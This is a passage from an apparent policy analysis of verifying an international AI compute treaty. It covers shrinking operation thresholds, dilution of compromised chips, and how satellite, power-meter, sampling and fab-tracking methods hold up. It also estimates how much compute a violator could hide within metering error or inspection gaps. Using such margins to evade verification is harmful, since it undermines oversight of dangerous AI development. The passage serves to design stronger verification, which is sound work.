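Algorithmic progress also weakens any rule based on operation counts. If the limit stays at 10²⁴ operations, then in two years a run just below it could produce what needs 9 × 10²⁴ operations today. To give the same protection, the limit would have to fall to about 10²³ by then. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that an agreement has to lower its threshold over time. They suggest studying whether restrictions on research could slow this decline, but don't estimate by how much.

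### Waiting for new chips to replace the old ones

Waiting for sound chips to replace compromised ones may not solve the problem, even though the compromised chips' share of computing capacity would shrink each year. If the world's total capacity doubles every year and every new chip is sound, that share falls to a half after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. At the 3.3-fold annual growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2022, it would fall to about 30, 9 and 3 percent.

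But new chips are unlikely to all be sound at first. If the flaw is in the silicon, a corrected design takes at least two years, and in the meantime factories would either stop or keep making flawed chips. If they keep going and the total number of chips doubles each year, there will be four times as many chips after two years, all of them compromised. The compromised share would fall to a half only after three years, and to an eighth after five.

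A smaller share also doesn't mean fewer chips. Suppose the compromised fleet amounts to five million H100e and no new flawed chips join it. A violator who diverts 10,000 of them has 0.2 percent of the original total, or 0.025 percent of the world's capacity three years later, but those chips can still perform the same number of operations. At the threefold rate, better algorithms would meanwhile have made each chip 27 times more useful. Even if 5 percent of the chips fail each year, the whole fleet could do more than 20 times as much after three years as on the day of the theft.

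Whether dilution helps depends on the agreement's purpose. If the purpose is to stop a rival from taking the lead, the old chips' share of total computing matters a lot. *Mechanisms* notes that developers with more computing tend to keep the most capable systems, so someone confined to old chips would probably fall behind. If the purpose is to prevent anyone from building a system above some level of danger, the absolute amount of computing matters, and growth in everyone else's capacity provides no protection. The draft treaty's fixed limits serve this second purpose.

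Dilution may still make inspectors' work easier. Once uncompromised chips do most of the world's computing, the verifying body could rely on their signatures and use its inspectors for the older chips. It could also pay owners to hand in compromised chips for destruction, which would reduce the number of those chips as well as their share of computing.

### Which methods last

Satellite images and electricity records will become less useful fastest, because the buildings and electrical loads they are used to detect keep getting smaller. Methods that depend on people may also weaken as projects need fewer staff.

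Power meters at declared sites hold up somewhat better. At the site with 50,000 H100s, a 3 percent metering error could hide two megawatts, enough to run about 1,500 H100s. With chips three years newer, the same power would supply about 6,300 H100e. Inspectors would therefore need more accurate calibration to keep the amount of computing capacity that could be hidden from growing. Software that recognizes training from a chip's power draw will probably need new reference recordings for new chips and new kinds of work.

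Counting chips by random sample stays reliable but becomes more expensive as algorithms improve. Suppose 1,000 missing chips are the smallest number that matters today. If algorithms improve threefold each year, that threshold falls to about 330 after one year and 110 after two. At a site with 50,000 chips, inspectors would need about 450 checks after one year and 1,330 after two, up from 150 today. Over those two years, the low-cost budget would grow from 180 inspectors to about 1,600. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly expect that monitoring known chips will remain feasible but cost more.

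Tracking new chips should keep working for years, because a handful of companies control production. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. Simpler factories might become a concern if the computing needed for a violation falls far enough, but they expect such a factory to remain easier to find than the data center it supplies.

Better algorithms hardly affect the power-off rule, since a chip without electricity can't compute anything. The rule lasts as long as the host grants access, as do inspections, seals and cameras.

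Inspectors can lose access suddenly. Iran agreed in Cairo in September 2025 to let inspectors return, but on 20 November it told the IAEA that the agreement was no longer valid (IAEA, 2026). Other efforts to gather evidence can also put access at risk. The Business Times reports that in November 2026 the US State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran replied that the reward could tempt IAEA inspectors to spy for the United States, and Grossi wrote to assure Iran that inspectors would protect confidential information. A verifying body that relies on both inspectors and paid informants should keep the two programs separate and bar its inspectors from claiming rewards.
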